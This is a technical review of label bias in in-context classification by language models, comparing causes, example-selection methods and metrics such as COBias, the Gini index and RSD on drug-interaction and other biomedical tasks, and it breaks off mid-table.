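The probability a model gives a label depends on the label word, the instructions and examples in the prompt, and the text being classified. Any of these can make a label more likely for reasons unrelated to the correct answer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorts label bias by its source. Vanilla-label bias is a model's tendency to predict a certain word regardless of context. Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including the choice and order of its examples. Domain-label bias comes from the typical vocabulary of the texts, as when ordinary medical words make "sick" more likely than "healthy".

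### Labels that appear often or last

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) ran the basic experiments on context-label bias in *Calibrate Before Use*. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. Changing only the order of the four reviews could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

One cause is majority label bias, the tendency to predict labels that are frequent among the examples. It is easiest to see with a single example, whose label GPT-3 often repeated. On a dataset of 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The bias also affects tasks without fixed labels. When GPT-3 completed factual statements, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although one of those four was correct only 24.7% of the time.

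The other cause is recency bias, a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. When the first three of four examples were positive and the last was negative, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, though only half were. In the factual task, it overused the first two answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the last by 16.

A model with these biases may still be good at telling the classes apart. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 68%, its accuracy would have been 94%. Inference-time corrections rely on this ability to separate the classes, because they can move a cut-off but can't add knowledge the model lacks.

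Medical prompts can't easily avoid either bias. Some label always has to come last in the list of examples. And if a DDI prompt has one example per class, four of its five examples are labeled with a type of interaction, though most test pairs have none.

### Common words and the vocabulary of a field

Vanilla-label bias can come from differences in how common the label words are in the text a model learned from. On the 14 topics, which were equally frequent in the test data, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how common a label word is on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it when the prompt had no examples. Renaming a class can therefore change its recall even if its definition stays the same. This matters for DDI, where the label for one class varies between studies.

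Fei and colleagues discovered domain-label bias with an experiment on random words. They made texts the length of an average tweet from words drawn at random from a dataset of tweets, which people had labelled "hate" or "neutral" in nearly equal numbers. These texts had the dataset's vocabulary but no coherent meaning. They gave the texts to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and measured the probability it gave each label. For comparison, they did the same with random English words.

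GPT-J gave the labels "hate" and "neutral" roughly equal probability when the input was random English words. When the random words came from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, so the vocabulary alone was nearly enough to determine the label. This effect did not appear with film reviews.

The researchers measure domain-label bias as half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

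$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y \mid \text{random English words}) - P(y \mid \text{random words from the dataset})\right|$$

If the English words gave exactly 0.5 for each label, the bias on the tweets would be (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest on detection tasks, in which a model decides whether a text contains hate or irony, for example. It was also larger on sentiment datasets from unusual domains, such as financial statements and poems, than on film reviews. GPT-J rarely beat random guessing on the datasets with the most bias. These datasets were largely the same for five models of different sizes, which suggests that the bias depends more on the task than on the model.

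Relation extraction has both risk factors, since it is a kind of detection and its vocabulary is rare in everyday text. But Fei and colleagues offer "sick" and "healthy" only as an illustration, and their main measurements come from tweets.

In *Delta-KNN*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge from a person's description of a picture whether that person was a patient or a healthy control. The model identified every patient in the test set of ADReSS, a public dataset, but also labelled 85% of the healthy people as patients. The prompt contained no examples, so they can't have caused these errors. A fixed preference for the word "patient" can't be the whole cause, because with the same prompt on Canary, a second dataset, the model correctly labelled 79% of patients and 68% of healthy people. Something about the ADReSS descriptions must have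 contributed. The instructions may have too, as they cast the model as an expert in Alzheimer's disease and listed the language features it should examine. A random-word test could help separate these causes.

The "N/A" check that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used on GPT-3 would miss domain-label bias, because it removes the text's vocabulary along with its meaning. "N/A" isn't neutral either. When Fei and colleagues used it to correct GPT-J on sentiment tasks, the model became more biased towards "positive". This may partly explain why calibration helped GPT-3 so little on DDI.

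Meaningless labels avoid this bias but can worsen performance, because the associations a model has learned for a label word also help it do the task. When the labels for the tweets were "X" and "Y", GPT-J had no domain-label bias and scored higher without correction. After a correction for the bias, however, "hate" and "neutral" worked best. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) reports a larger loss in a study of online advertising for illegal goods and services, where the false positive rate rose from 8% to 42% without meaningful labels.

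### Do attention heads copy the labels?

Researchers have tried to trace context-label bias to particular parts of the model. The main candidates are attention heads, components that weight each earlier position in the text and pass on information in proportion to those weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads as ones that complete repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads make B more likely when A appears again. In the drug-interaction prompt shown earlier, "mechanism" follows "Interaction:" in the solved example, and "Interaction:" appears again at the end. A head that only completed patterns would favour "mechanism" regardless of the new sentence's content.

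Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, attribute uneven recall across classes to these heads, but don't test the claim. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, tested a version of it on Llama-7B and GPT-J. They labelled sentences "foo" or "bar", so the models could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. Disabling 12 heads, about 1% of the total, cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Those 12 heads gave more weight to the labels of examples that resembled the new sentence, and passed those labels on.

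That would explain majority label bias, because the weights of examples with the same label add up. If a new text resembles all four examples equally and three of them are positive, each example's label gets a weight of 0.25, so "positive" gets 0.75 in total and "negative" gets 0.25. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that recency bias comes from the signal that encodes each word's position in the text. When they adjusted the heads to counter each bias, majority label bias fell by 22% and recency bias by 17%. Most of both biases remained, either because the adjustments were too crude or because much of the bias arises outside those heads.

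*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a more complete account, based on three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers store the class of each example at the position of its label. About ninety heads in later layers then compare the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. About two dozen other heads counteract the label that appeared most recently, and disabling them made the models favour that label. On this account, the amount of recency bias that remains depends on how well these heads offset the models' tendency to favour the most recent label.

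Their results also complicate the explanation that the effects of repeated labels add together. On longer prompts, the total weight that a head gave to matching labels stayed roughly constant, so extra examples only divided it into smaller shares. Three copies of a label therefore need not have three times the effect of one, though this doesn't refute Yu and Ananiadou, who studied different models.

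Copying may not be the main way larger models use examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* and found that accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, which form a compact representation of the task, and less on induction heads, which copy from earlier text. This was especially true of the larger models. However, a head that adds little to accuracy could still bias the model towards one label, so the result doesn't establish what causes the bias.

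The evidence that some attention heads copy labels is strong, since researchers changed the heads and saw the answers change. But most of it comes from small models, tasks with two classes and everyday sentences, and it covers only the influence of the examples. When Gao and Gao used real words as labels, the part of the answer that followed the words' meaning came from outside the circuit they had traced. For medical labels such as "effect" and "advice", copying by attention heads is a plausible but untested explanation.

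### How one example changes the answers on DDI

Lin and colleagues ran the DDI test three times on both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, using a different randomly chosen example in the prompt each time. The table gives the recall for each class in each run, in per cent, before any correction. The last column is the sum of the five recalls.

| Model and run | none | effect | mechanism | advice | int | Sum |
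|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, run 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 102 |
| 13B, run 2 | 0.0 | 91.4 | 0.3 | 17.7 | 39.6 | 149 |
| 13B, run 3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 84.1 | 54.8 | 88.5 | 228 |
| 70B, run 1 | 0.1 | 86.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 19.8 | 114 |
| 70B, run 2 | 8.7 | 64.2 | 3.0 | 18.1 | 56.3 | 150 |
| 70B, run 3 | 0.5 | 64.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 | 58.3 | 167 |

Llama-2-13B found all 302 "mechanism" pairs in the first run but only one in the second, which used a different example. Its recall for "effect" rose from 0% to 91% and then fell to 1%.

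The sums of the recalls help to separate label bias from a failure to use the text. A model that ignored the text would give each label to the same share of every class, so its recalls would add up to 100%. The first run of Llama-2-13B comes very close to that. In the third run, the recalls for "mechanism" (84%) and "int" (89%) alone add up to far more than 100%, so the model must have been telling these two classes apart. But it still almost never answered "none" and missed nearly all the "effect" pairs. The example changed both which labels the model favoured and how much it used the sentence.

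The models did badly on the null class in every run. Answering "none" to everything would score 83%, but average accuracy was 7.2% for Llama-2-13B and 8.8% for Llama-2-70B. With another prompt, Llama-2-13B had a recall of 37% for "none" in Lin and You's confusion table. A confusion table from one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model will behave with another.

The larger model was more consistent, favouring "effect" over "mechanism" in all three runs, but it was no better at distinguishing the classes. Its sums averaged 144, compared with 160 for the smaller model, although three runs are too few to rank the two models.

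Lin and colleagues don't report the examples' labels, so we can't tell directly whether the models just copied them. The first run of Llama-2-13B looks like copying, but Llama-2-70B mostly favoured "effect" in its first run. The runs are numbered by random seed, so both models probably saw the same example in run 1. If they did, copying can't explain both results.

More examples didn't solve the problem. With five random examples, the average accuracy of Llama-2-13B rose to 34.1%, but the standard deviation over the three runs was 42.1 points. One run must therefore have scored between 81% and 83%, while the other two averaged about 10%. A model that answers "none" every time gets almost exactly the same score as the best run.

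Majority label bias could produce this pattern. About 85% of the DDI training pairs are null, so five pairs drawn at random have a 44% chance (0.85⁵) of all being null. A prompt that shows only "none" could easily lead the model to repeat that label. With one example per class instead, recall for "none" was 0%, 0% and 2%, and accuracy averaged 9.7%.

### How medical researchers choose and order examples

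The Alzheimer's study tested Delta-KNN, a method for choosing better examples. Delta-KNN starts from a set of labelled texts and measures how much using each one as an example in the prompt raises the probability of the correct label for each of the others. For a new person, it finds the 13 labelled texts most similar to that person's description and selects the examples that helped most on those 13. Each prompt has four examples, two from patients and two from healthy people. The table gives the results on the ADReSS test set for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. AUC is the chance that a random patient gets a higher score than a random healthy person, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

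| Examples | Patients identified | Healthy people identified | AUC | Lowest and highest accuracy over 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 15.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Four random | 93.1 | 58.3 | 81.5 | 68.8–81.2 |
| Four most similar | 91.7 | 48.6 | 80.0 | 66.7–77.1 |
| Four from Delta-KNN | 70.8 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 76.0–83.3 |

Four examples of any kind reduced the bias towards "patient". Most of the gain in AUC came from including any examples, and choosing them with Delta-KNN added another four points over choosing them at random. Delta-KNN also reversed the bias, so that the model missed 29% of patients, compared with 7% with random examples. *Delta-KNN* presents this as the best result because it has the highest accuracy, 80.5% (the two recalls imply about 78.5%). A clinic that screens for dementia might prefer the random examples.

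Changing the order of the examples changed accuracy by 12 points when they were chosen at random and by 7 when they were chosen with Delta-KNN. With only one example, most selection methods did worse than using no examples, as GPT-3 did on the 14 topics. The researchers suspect that uneven labels are the cause here too. The ADReSS and Canary datasets include only 156 and 130 people, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

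Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning* that examples should be varied as well as relevant. Their method, Dual-Div, first picks 100 candidates that cover the range of the labelled texts and differ from one another. It then picks the three that best suit the new cases. To measure variety, it represents each text as a vector and computes a determinant that is larger when the vectors point in more varied directions.

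On DDI, Llama-3.1-8B reached a macro-F1 of 0.31 with Dual-Div, up from 0.26 with a method that draws candidates at random and keeps the most similar. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.25 to 0.29. Both models had first been briefly fine-tuned on each dataset to reduce formatting errors, so these results don't come from in-context learning alone. Even so, accuracy on DDI was 73% for Llama and 75% for Qwen, below the 83% from always answering "none". Dual-Div measures variety in the texts, not the labels, and three examples can't cover five classes anyway.

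Wang and colleagues also tested all six orders of the three examples. They describe Dual-Div as robust to order, and it was for finding chemical and protein names and for classifying health advice. On DDI, Dual-Div had a higher average score than an earlier method that ignores variety, but its scores varied more with order. When they used a different program to compute the vectors, adding variety made DDI results more stable. It is hard to predict from one dataset or program how much order will matter on another.

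The wording of the instructions can also bias a model towards certain classes, according to Lin and colleagues, who cite the 2024 study *Open (clinical) LLMs are sensitive to instruction phrasings* by Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues. In the Alzheimer's study, Llama-3.1-8B with examples from Delta-KNN reached 63% accuracy on Canary with a bare prompt and 79% with one that explained the task, listed relevant features of language and asked for a guided analysis. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, did best when it answered directly. The comparison of prompts gives only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of the change was due to label bias.

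### Do more examples, larger models or visible reasoning help?

Adding examples often raises accuracy, but it doesn't reliably reduce label bias. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples even when they used 16. On three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 52% for GPT-3 with no examples, 47% with eight and 48% with 16. In biomedical tests, Dual-Div usually worked best with three to five examples, and Delta-KNN with four. Other selection methods did worse than Delta-KNN even with 20, 50 or 80. Long prompts were more successful in the study of illegal advertising, where accuracy stopped rising at about 32 examples for two classes and was still rising at 128 for 13 classes. Wu and colleagues didn't report whether the extra examples also made the models' errors more even across labels.

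Larger models are often less sensitive to the order of examples, with exceptions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on news topics, general knowledge questions and mathematics. For each task they made ten sets of examples and put each set in ten different orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the best and worst of ten orders are typically about six points apart. In the Qwen2.5 family, the standard deviation across orders fell from 2.2 points for the smallest model to 1.2 for the largest, but in the Llama 3 family the largest model was the most sensitive, at 2.8. For GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, it was 2.3. A good order for one mathematics dataset was no better than average on another, so no order is safe to recommend in general.

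Six points is far less than the 39 that Zhao and colleagues saw in 2021. Newer models are probably part of the reason, but the test was also less demanding. Every classification prompt had two examples per class, which rules out majority label bias, and *Order Matters* reports only accuracy, which can hide large changes in recall for individual classes. In the one-example DDI runs of Llama-2-13B, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, while recall for "mechanism" went from 100% to 0.3%.

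Visible reasoning doesn't remove these effects. Llama-3.1-8B labelled most healthy people in ADReSS as patients although its prompt asked for a guided analysis first, and the 12-point spread across orders occurred with the same kind of prompt. In *Order Matters*, the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were the most sensitive to order of all 15, at 3.6 and 2.9 points. Both are small, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the study left out the full GPT-5 and Claude, so its results don't show whether visible reasoning would remove the effects in the strongest models.

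Order also affects much stronger reasoning models in a related task. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave fifteen recent models 2,000 short texts at a time and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The correct answer doesn't depend on order, yet every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst orders. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap. The models usually did best when the texts with the majority label came first, the opposite of recency bias.

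The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 72% of the 222 reasoning records for wrong answers, the model mainly worked through the texts in order from the start, and it typically stopped within the first 200. Telling three of the models to consider every text did not consistently improve their answers. The texts had no labels and the model gave one answer for the whole set, so these findings don't apply directly to in-context examples. They are more directly relevant to a hospital that wants to paste hundreds of notes into one prompt and ask for the most common diagnosis.

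## How is uneven accuracy across labels measured?

A confusion table gives every detail of a classifier's errors, but comparing many models and tasks calls for a single number. For label bias on DDI, that number has mostly been COBias, short for "contextual oddity bias", which Lin and You introduced. It is the average gap in class recall over all pairs of classes. With N classes, where A is the recall of each class:

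$$\text{COBias} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|A_i - A_j\right|$$

DDI has five classes, which make ten pairs. In the first section's confusion table for Llama-2-13B, the recalls are 36.9% for "none", 9.2% for "effect", 40.7% for "mechanism", 16.3% for "advice" and 10.4% for "int". The widest gap, between "mechanism" and "effect", is about 32 points, and the narrowest, between "int" and "effect", is about 1. The ten gaps add up to 179, so their average, which is COBias, is 17.9.

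The "oddity" in the name refers to what Lin and You call the odd class, the wrong label that a model gives most often to the members of a class. When Llama-2-13B sorted news stories by topic, for example, it put 822 of 1,240 technology stories under "business", so "business" was the odd class for technology. The single-pair version of COBias compares each class only with its odd class:

$$\text{COBias}_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|A_{\text{odd}(i)} - A_i\right|$$

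In the DDI table, "none" is the odd class for all four types of interaction, and "mechanism" is the odd class for "none". The single-pair score is 16.5, close to the full COBias score. The two scores can differ much more, as when Llama-2-13B averaged 45.6 on COBias and 71.8 on the single-pair version over the three DDI prompts with one random example. When a model predicts one label for nearly every input, the single-pair version measures only the accuracy gaps between that label and the others, while COBias also includes the small gaps among the other labels.

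Neither version directly measures which labels the errors go to. In the table, missed "mechanism" pairs were most often labeled "none", although "none" has lower recall than "mechanism". Lin and You noticed the same problem with their news topics. They also tried using the share of each class's examples that were misclassified as its odd class, but corrections fitted to that share left some classes with much lower recall than others.

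### A classifier that always answers "none"

A program that labels every drug pair in DDI "none" has a recall of 100% for that class and 0% for the other four. Four of the ten pairs of classes have a gap of 100 points and six have no gap, so COBias is 400/10 = 40. Accuracy is 4,737 out of 5,716, or 82.9%.

A program that always answers "mechanism" also has a COBias of 40, but its accuracy is only 5.3%. Llama-2-13B behaved almost exactly like this in the first of its three one-example runs, where its COBias works out to 40.5. COBias therefore doesn't show whether a classifier over-uses the most common label or a rare one.

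The COBias score for always giving the same answer also depends on the number of classes, N. It is 200/N, which is 100 for a yes/no task, 67 for PubMedQA's three answers, 40 for DDI and 14 for a task with 14 topics. A COBias of 30 would be moderate on a yes/no task, but on the 14-topic task it would be about twice the score for always giving the same answer.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests what happens when a correction aims only at accuracy. Their method adjusts a model's label probabilities to minimise a score that combines the error rate, COBias, and a term that rewards agreement between predicted and true classes. They removed COBias from the score and refitted the correction for Llama-2-13B, with and without the agreement term. The table gives accuracy and COBias on DDI, in per cent.

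| Examples in the prompt | Error rate only | Error rate and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 82.2 / 39.8 | 82.9 / 40.0 |
| Five | 82.8 / 40.0 | 82.9 / 40.2 |
| One per class | 82.8 / 40.1 | 82.9 / 40.1 |
| *Always "none", for comparison* | *82.9 / 40.0* | *82.9 / 40.0* |

The corrected model almost certainly answered "none" to nearly every pair, so the rise in one-example accuracy from 7.2% to 82% overstates the improvement. This is an inference, because Lin and colleagues don't give the class recalls for this experiment, but six corrections would be unlikely to match the results of always answering "none" so closely on both accuracy and COBias by chance. COBias values slightly above 40 also fit, since COBias rises from 40 to 40.2 if recall for one type of interaction rises from 0% to 1%.

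Lin and colleagues argue from the experiment that a correction should target COBias explicitly, because dropping that target doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. This holds for two of their general datasets. On DDI, dropping it raised accuracy by 29 points with one example, but apparently because the classifier stopped identifying interactions. The stronger argument for including COBias on DDI is that a useless classifier can score high accuracy there.

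On PubMedQA, correcting for error rate alone gave 71.3% accuracy with one example, well above the 55.2% from always answering "yes", so the model was still using the text. Its COBias was 58.8. If a classifier never answers "maybe", its COBias is two-thirds of the higher of its recalls for "yes" and "no". A COBias of 58.8 would therefore fit a recall of 88% for one of them and 0% for "maybe", though other combinations are possible.

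### Four classifiers and five measures

Balanced accuracy is the average of the class recalls. It is therefore the sum of recalls from the previous section divided by the number of classes, and any classifier that ignores the text scores 20% on DDI. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the number of correct answers with the number expected by chance. If s is the number of items, c the number of correct answers, and t and p the numbers of true and predicted items in each class:

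$$\text{MCC} = \frac{cs - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. When a classifier always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0, which researchers usually count as 0.

The table shows these measures for Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5, calculated from Lin and You's confusion tables, and for two programs that ignore the text. One program always answers "none", and the other picks each label with 20% probability. The figures for random guessing are long-run averages, and macro-F1 includes the null class.

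| Classifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "none" | 82.9% | 20.0% | 18.1% | 0 | 40.0 |
| Random guessing | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.9% | 0 | near 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 34.1% | 22.7% | 16.2% | 0.03 | 17.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.7% | 42.6% | 20.8% | 0.12 | 27.7 |

The constant answer scores best on accuracy, while random guessing scores best on COBias. Random guessing would have a COBias of exactly 0 on an infinitely large test set, but about 3 on the DDI test set, because recall for a class with only 96 pairs varies by several points by chance. COBias differences of that size therefore mean little.

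Always predicting the null class gives a macro-F1 of 18 here, higher than Llama-2-13B's, even though macro-F1 is often recommended for uneven classes. All 18 points come from the null class, so leaving that class out reduces the score to 0.

Only balanced accuracy and the MCC rank both models above both programs. Llama-2-13B labelled 1,951 pairs correctly, only about 76 more than expected if its answers were shuffled at random. GPT-3.5 labelled 1,239 correctly, against about 922 expected by chance, so it distinguished the classes better despite its lower accuracy. However, balanced accuracy overstates GPT-3.5's performance because it ignores the thousands of null pairs that the model labelled as interactions. The MCC, which accounts for these errors, is 0.12.

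COBias makes GPT-3.5 look more biased than Llama-2-13B. This is partly because low recalls leave little room for gaps. Lin (2026), in *Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index in Prompt-Based Classification*, proposes a measure that allows for this, borrowed from the study of income inequality. The Gini index divides the gaps by the average recall:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{N-1}{2N \times \text{average recall}} \times \text{COBias}$$

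If every recall doubles, COBias doubles but the Gini index stays the same. On the two confusion tables, the Gini index is higher for Llama-2-13B (0.32) than for GPT-3.5 (0.26), the reverse of their order by COBias.

The choice of measure can also change which task looks worse. In one of Lin's examples, Llama-2-13B has recalls of 85%, 98%, 97% and 19% on four news topics. In another, Llama-2-70B has recalls of 0%, 87%, 3%, 4% and 20% on DDI. COBias is slightly higher for the news topics (0.42 against 0.38 as a fraction), but the Gini index is much higher for DDI (0.67 against 0.21). COBias measures the size of the gaps in recall between classes, while the Gini index measures how far a few classes dominate. Lin treats a Gini index above 0.4 as strong imbalance, but that threshold comes from a study of how China distributes health resources and has no established meaning for classifiers. Random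 guessing also scores near 0 on the Gini index.

### Biased answers and biased probabilities

COBias uses only the model's final answers. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, argue that researchers should also measure bias in the probabilities behind them. Their measure for answers is the relative standard deviation (RSD), which is the typical distance of the class recalls from overall accuracy, divided by that accuracy:

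$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{accuracy}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(A_i - \text{accuracy}\right)^2}$$

For the probabilities, they use a bias score. They take labelled texts, average the model's label probabilities within each true class, and then average those results so that every class counts equally. The bias score is half the total difference between this average and an even split:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left|\bar p_j - \frac{1}{N}\right|$$

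Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" a probability of 0.45 for every text. The bias score is only 0.05, but the model always answers "yes", so its recall is 100% for "yes" and 0% for "no". If the two classes are equally common, RSD is 1. Conversely, a model may lean towards "yes" on average and still classify clear cases correctly, so the bias would affect only the difficult ones.

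Reif and Schwartz tested both measures on 279 English classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions. They used up to 1,000 test items per task and prompts with up to 16 examples. The ten models were the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B. Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

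Label bias was common. With two or fewer examples, the Llama-2 models had an average RSD of at least 0.6, and the versions without instruction tuning scored around 0.9. Eight examples reduced the RSD to about 0.4, and 16 brought little further improvement. The other models followed similar trends. For two equally common classes and 70% accuracy, an RSD of 0.4 means recall is 98% for one class and 42% for the other.

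Instruction tuning and larger size both lowered RSD, which is computed from a model's answers, but the bias score, which is computed from its probabilities, was often higher in the tuned and larger models. Reif and Schwartz infer that these models became more confident about some classes than about others. Bias can therefore appear to improve or worsen depending on the measure.

The labels of the in-context examples mattered less than earlier work with GPT-3 suggested. On 197 tasks with two labels and eight examples, an uneven mix of labels had little effect on either measure until more than three-quarters of the examples shared a label. A DDI prompt with five null examples would exceed that threshold.

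The choice of examples in the prompt mattered more. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama-2-7B five different sets of eight examples per task. With the best-performing set for each task, the average F1 was 0.57 and RSD was 0.38. With the worst, F1 fell to 0.36 and RSD rose to 1.08. They report a correlation of −0.74 between performance and RSD, and conclude that poor results often come from prompts that increase bias. However, some of that correlation results from how RSD is calculated, since it divides by accuracy.

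Dividing by overall accuracy also makes RSD misleading when one class is very common. On the DDI tables, RSD is 0.90 for a program that always answers "none" and 1.33 for GPT-3.5, so the program that ignores the text appears less biased than GPT-3.5. Measuring the spread around average recall, and dividing by average recall instead, gives 2.0 for the program and 0.47 for GPT-3.5.

The study tested models from 2023 with at most 40 billion parameters, so its numbers may not hold for current models. Outsiders also can't compute the bias score for a model whose provider withholds the label probabilities.

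### Two meanings of "calibration"

In work on label bias, calibration usually means adjusting a model's label probabilities to remove its preference for certain labels. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, for example, applied contextual calibration to GPT-3. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the word this way, for a method that corrects a model's preference for labels of a certain length.

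In medical statistics and forecasting, calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. Of 100 answers each given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. According to Reif and Schwartz, methods for this kind of calibration inspired contextual calibration, which may explain the shared name. They also call a model with a high bias score "uncalibrated", which mixes the two meanings.

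A model can have well-calibrated confidence and still be biased toward one label. For example, a classifier could give every DDI pair the same probabilities, equal to the prevalence of each class: 83% for "none", 6% for "effect", 5% for "mechanism", 4% for "advice" and 2% for "int". It would always answer "none" with 83% confidence and be right 83% of the time, so its confidence would be perfectly calibrated despite its extreme label bias. Contextual calibration would change every probability to 20%, which would remove the preference for "none" but greatly underestimate the chance that a pair has no interaction.

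The difference matters if a drug-safety team wants a pharmacist to review only the answers the model is unsure about. After correcting for label bias, the team would need to recheck the confidence scores on labelled cases with the same mix of classes as its real texts.

### What COBias leaves out

Equal recall doesn't imply that the predictions are trustworthy. A classifier that correctly labels 80% of the pairs in every DDI class and spreads its errors evenly over the other four labels has a COBias of 0. It would correctly label about 77 of the 96 "int" pairs but also give that label to about 281 other pairs, so its precision for "int" would be 21%. If every class had the same number of pairs, its precision would be 80%, but COBias would still be 0.

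*MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, measures such over-use with a bias ratio, the number of times language models chose a label divided by the number of times human annotators did. The models labelled posts as sarcastic a quarter as often as the annotators did and as hateful a fifth as often, and they over-used fallback labels such as "other". On DDI, Llama-2-13B instead under-used "none", with a bias ratio of 0.44, and over-used "int", with a ratio of 6.4.

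Precision is recall divided by the bias ratio, so the bias ratio adds the information about precision that COBias lacks. The bias ratio isn't enough alone, because a program that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would have a ratio of 1 for every class.

COBias also treats all classes as interchangeable. A classifier with 90% recall for "none" and 50% for each type of interaction has a COBias of 16. So does one with 50% recall for "none" and 90% for each type of interaction, although the first misses far more interactions and the second raises far more false alarms.

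The measure also ignores which wrong label a text receives, though some mistakes do more harm than others. In the confusion table, Llama-2-13B labelled 101 "advice" pairs as another interaction type and 84 as "none". A pharmacist who checked every flagged sentence would still see the 101 warnings but would miss the 84.

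## Is label bias worse on biomedical text than on general text?

Llama-2 models had more uneven recall on two biomedical tasks than on five general ones. The gap was large with some prompts, but the seven tasks differ in many ways besides subject matter. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for models from 2025 or 2026.

### The direct comparison

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on DDI, PubMedQA and five general tasks: sorting news stories (AGNews) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) by topic, rating film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5), sorting questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC) and deciding whether one statement follows from another (RTE). The prompt contained one random example, five random examples or one example per class. They also tested Llama-2-70B with one example. Lin and You had already tested Llama-2-7B and GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5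 billion parameters, on the same tasks.

The table gives averages in per cent before any correction. Each score is itself an average over three choices of examples.

| Model | Examples | Accuracy, general | Accuracy, biomedical | COBias, general | COBias, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | one | 40.3 | 34.9 | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | one | 70.1 | 23.5 | 35.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | one | 70.7 | 31.2 | 35.4 | 53.4 |
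| Llama-2-13B | five | 68.5 | 52.3 | 35.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | one per class | 74.2 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 30.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | one | 76.2 | 41.7 | 25.1 | 48.8 |

With one example, Llama-2-13B's COBias was 18 points higher on the biomedical tasks than on the general ones. The gap shrank to 13 points with five random examples and to under 7 with one example per class. With one example per class, COBias was 20.9 on PubMedQA, which is below the general average, and 39.7 on DDI, so the whole remaining gap came from DDI. The biomedical accuracy of 52.3% with five random examples is misleadingly high because the model apparently answered "none" almost every time in one of the three DDI runs.

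The gap also grew with model size, from zero for GPT-2-XL to 24 points for Llama-2-70B, mostly because COBias on general text halved from 50 to 25. On the biomedical tasks, COBias varied between 41 and 53 with no clear trend. Llama-2-70B had a somewhat lower COBias than Llama-2-13B on DDI (36.0 against 45.6) and about the same on PubMedQA (61.5 against 61.2).

### What else differs between the tasks

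Two datasets are weak evidence for a claim about a whole field. The next table splits the one-example result for Llama-2-13B by task. Balanced accuracy (average class recall) comes from Lin and You's recall figures. COBias is at its maximum when the model gets every item right in half of the classes and every item wrong in the others, or as close to an even split as the number of classes allows.

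| Task | Classes | COBias | Highest possible COBias | Balanced accuracy | Class with lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 28.3 | 66.7 | 79.8% | technology, 48.0% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 16.2 | 53.8 | 89.4% | nature, 44.2% |
| SST-5 | 5 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 38.5% | okay, 0.0% |
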